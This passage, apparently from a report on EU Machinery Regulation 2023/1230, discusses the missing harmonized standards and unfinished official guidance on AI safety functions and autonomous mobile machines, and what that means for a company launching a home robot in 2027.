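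Detailed guidance is also incomplete. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonized machinery standards for AI don't exist yet, although the essential safety requirements still apply in full. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved four chapters of the official guide in November 2026, but the parts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. A company that launches a home robot in early 2027 will probably have to set its own limit for harm from unrecognized objects and be ready to justify it.
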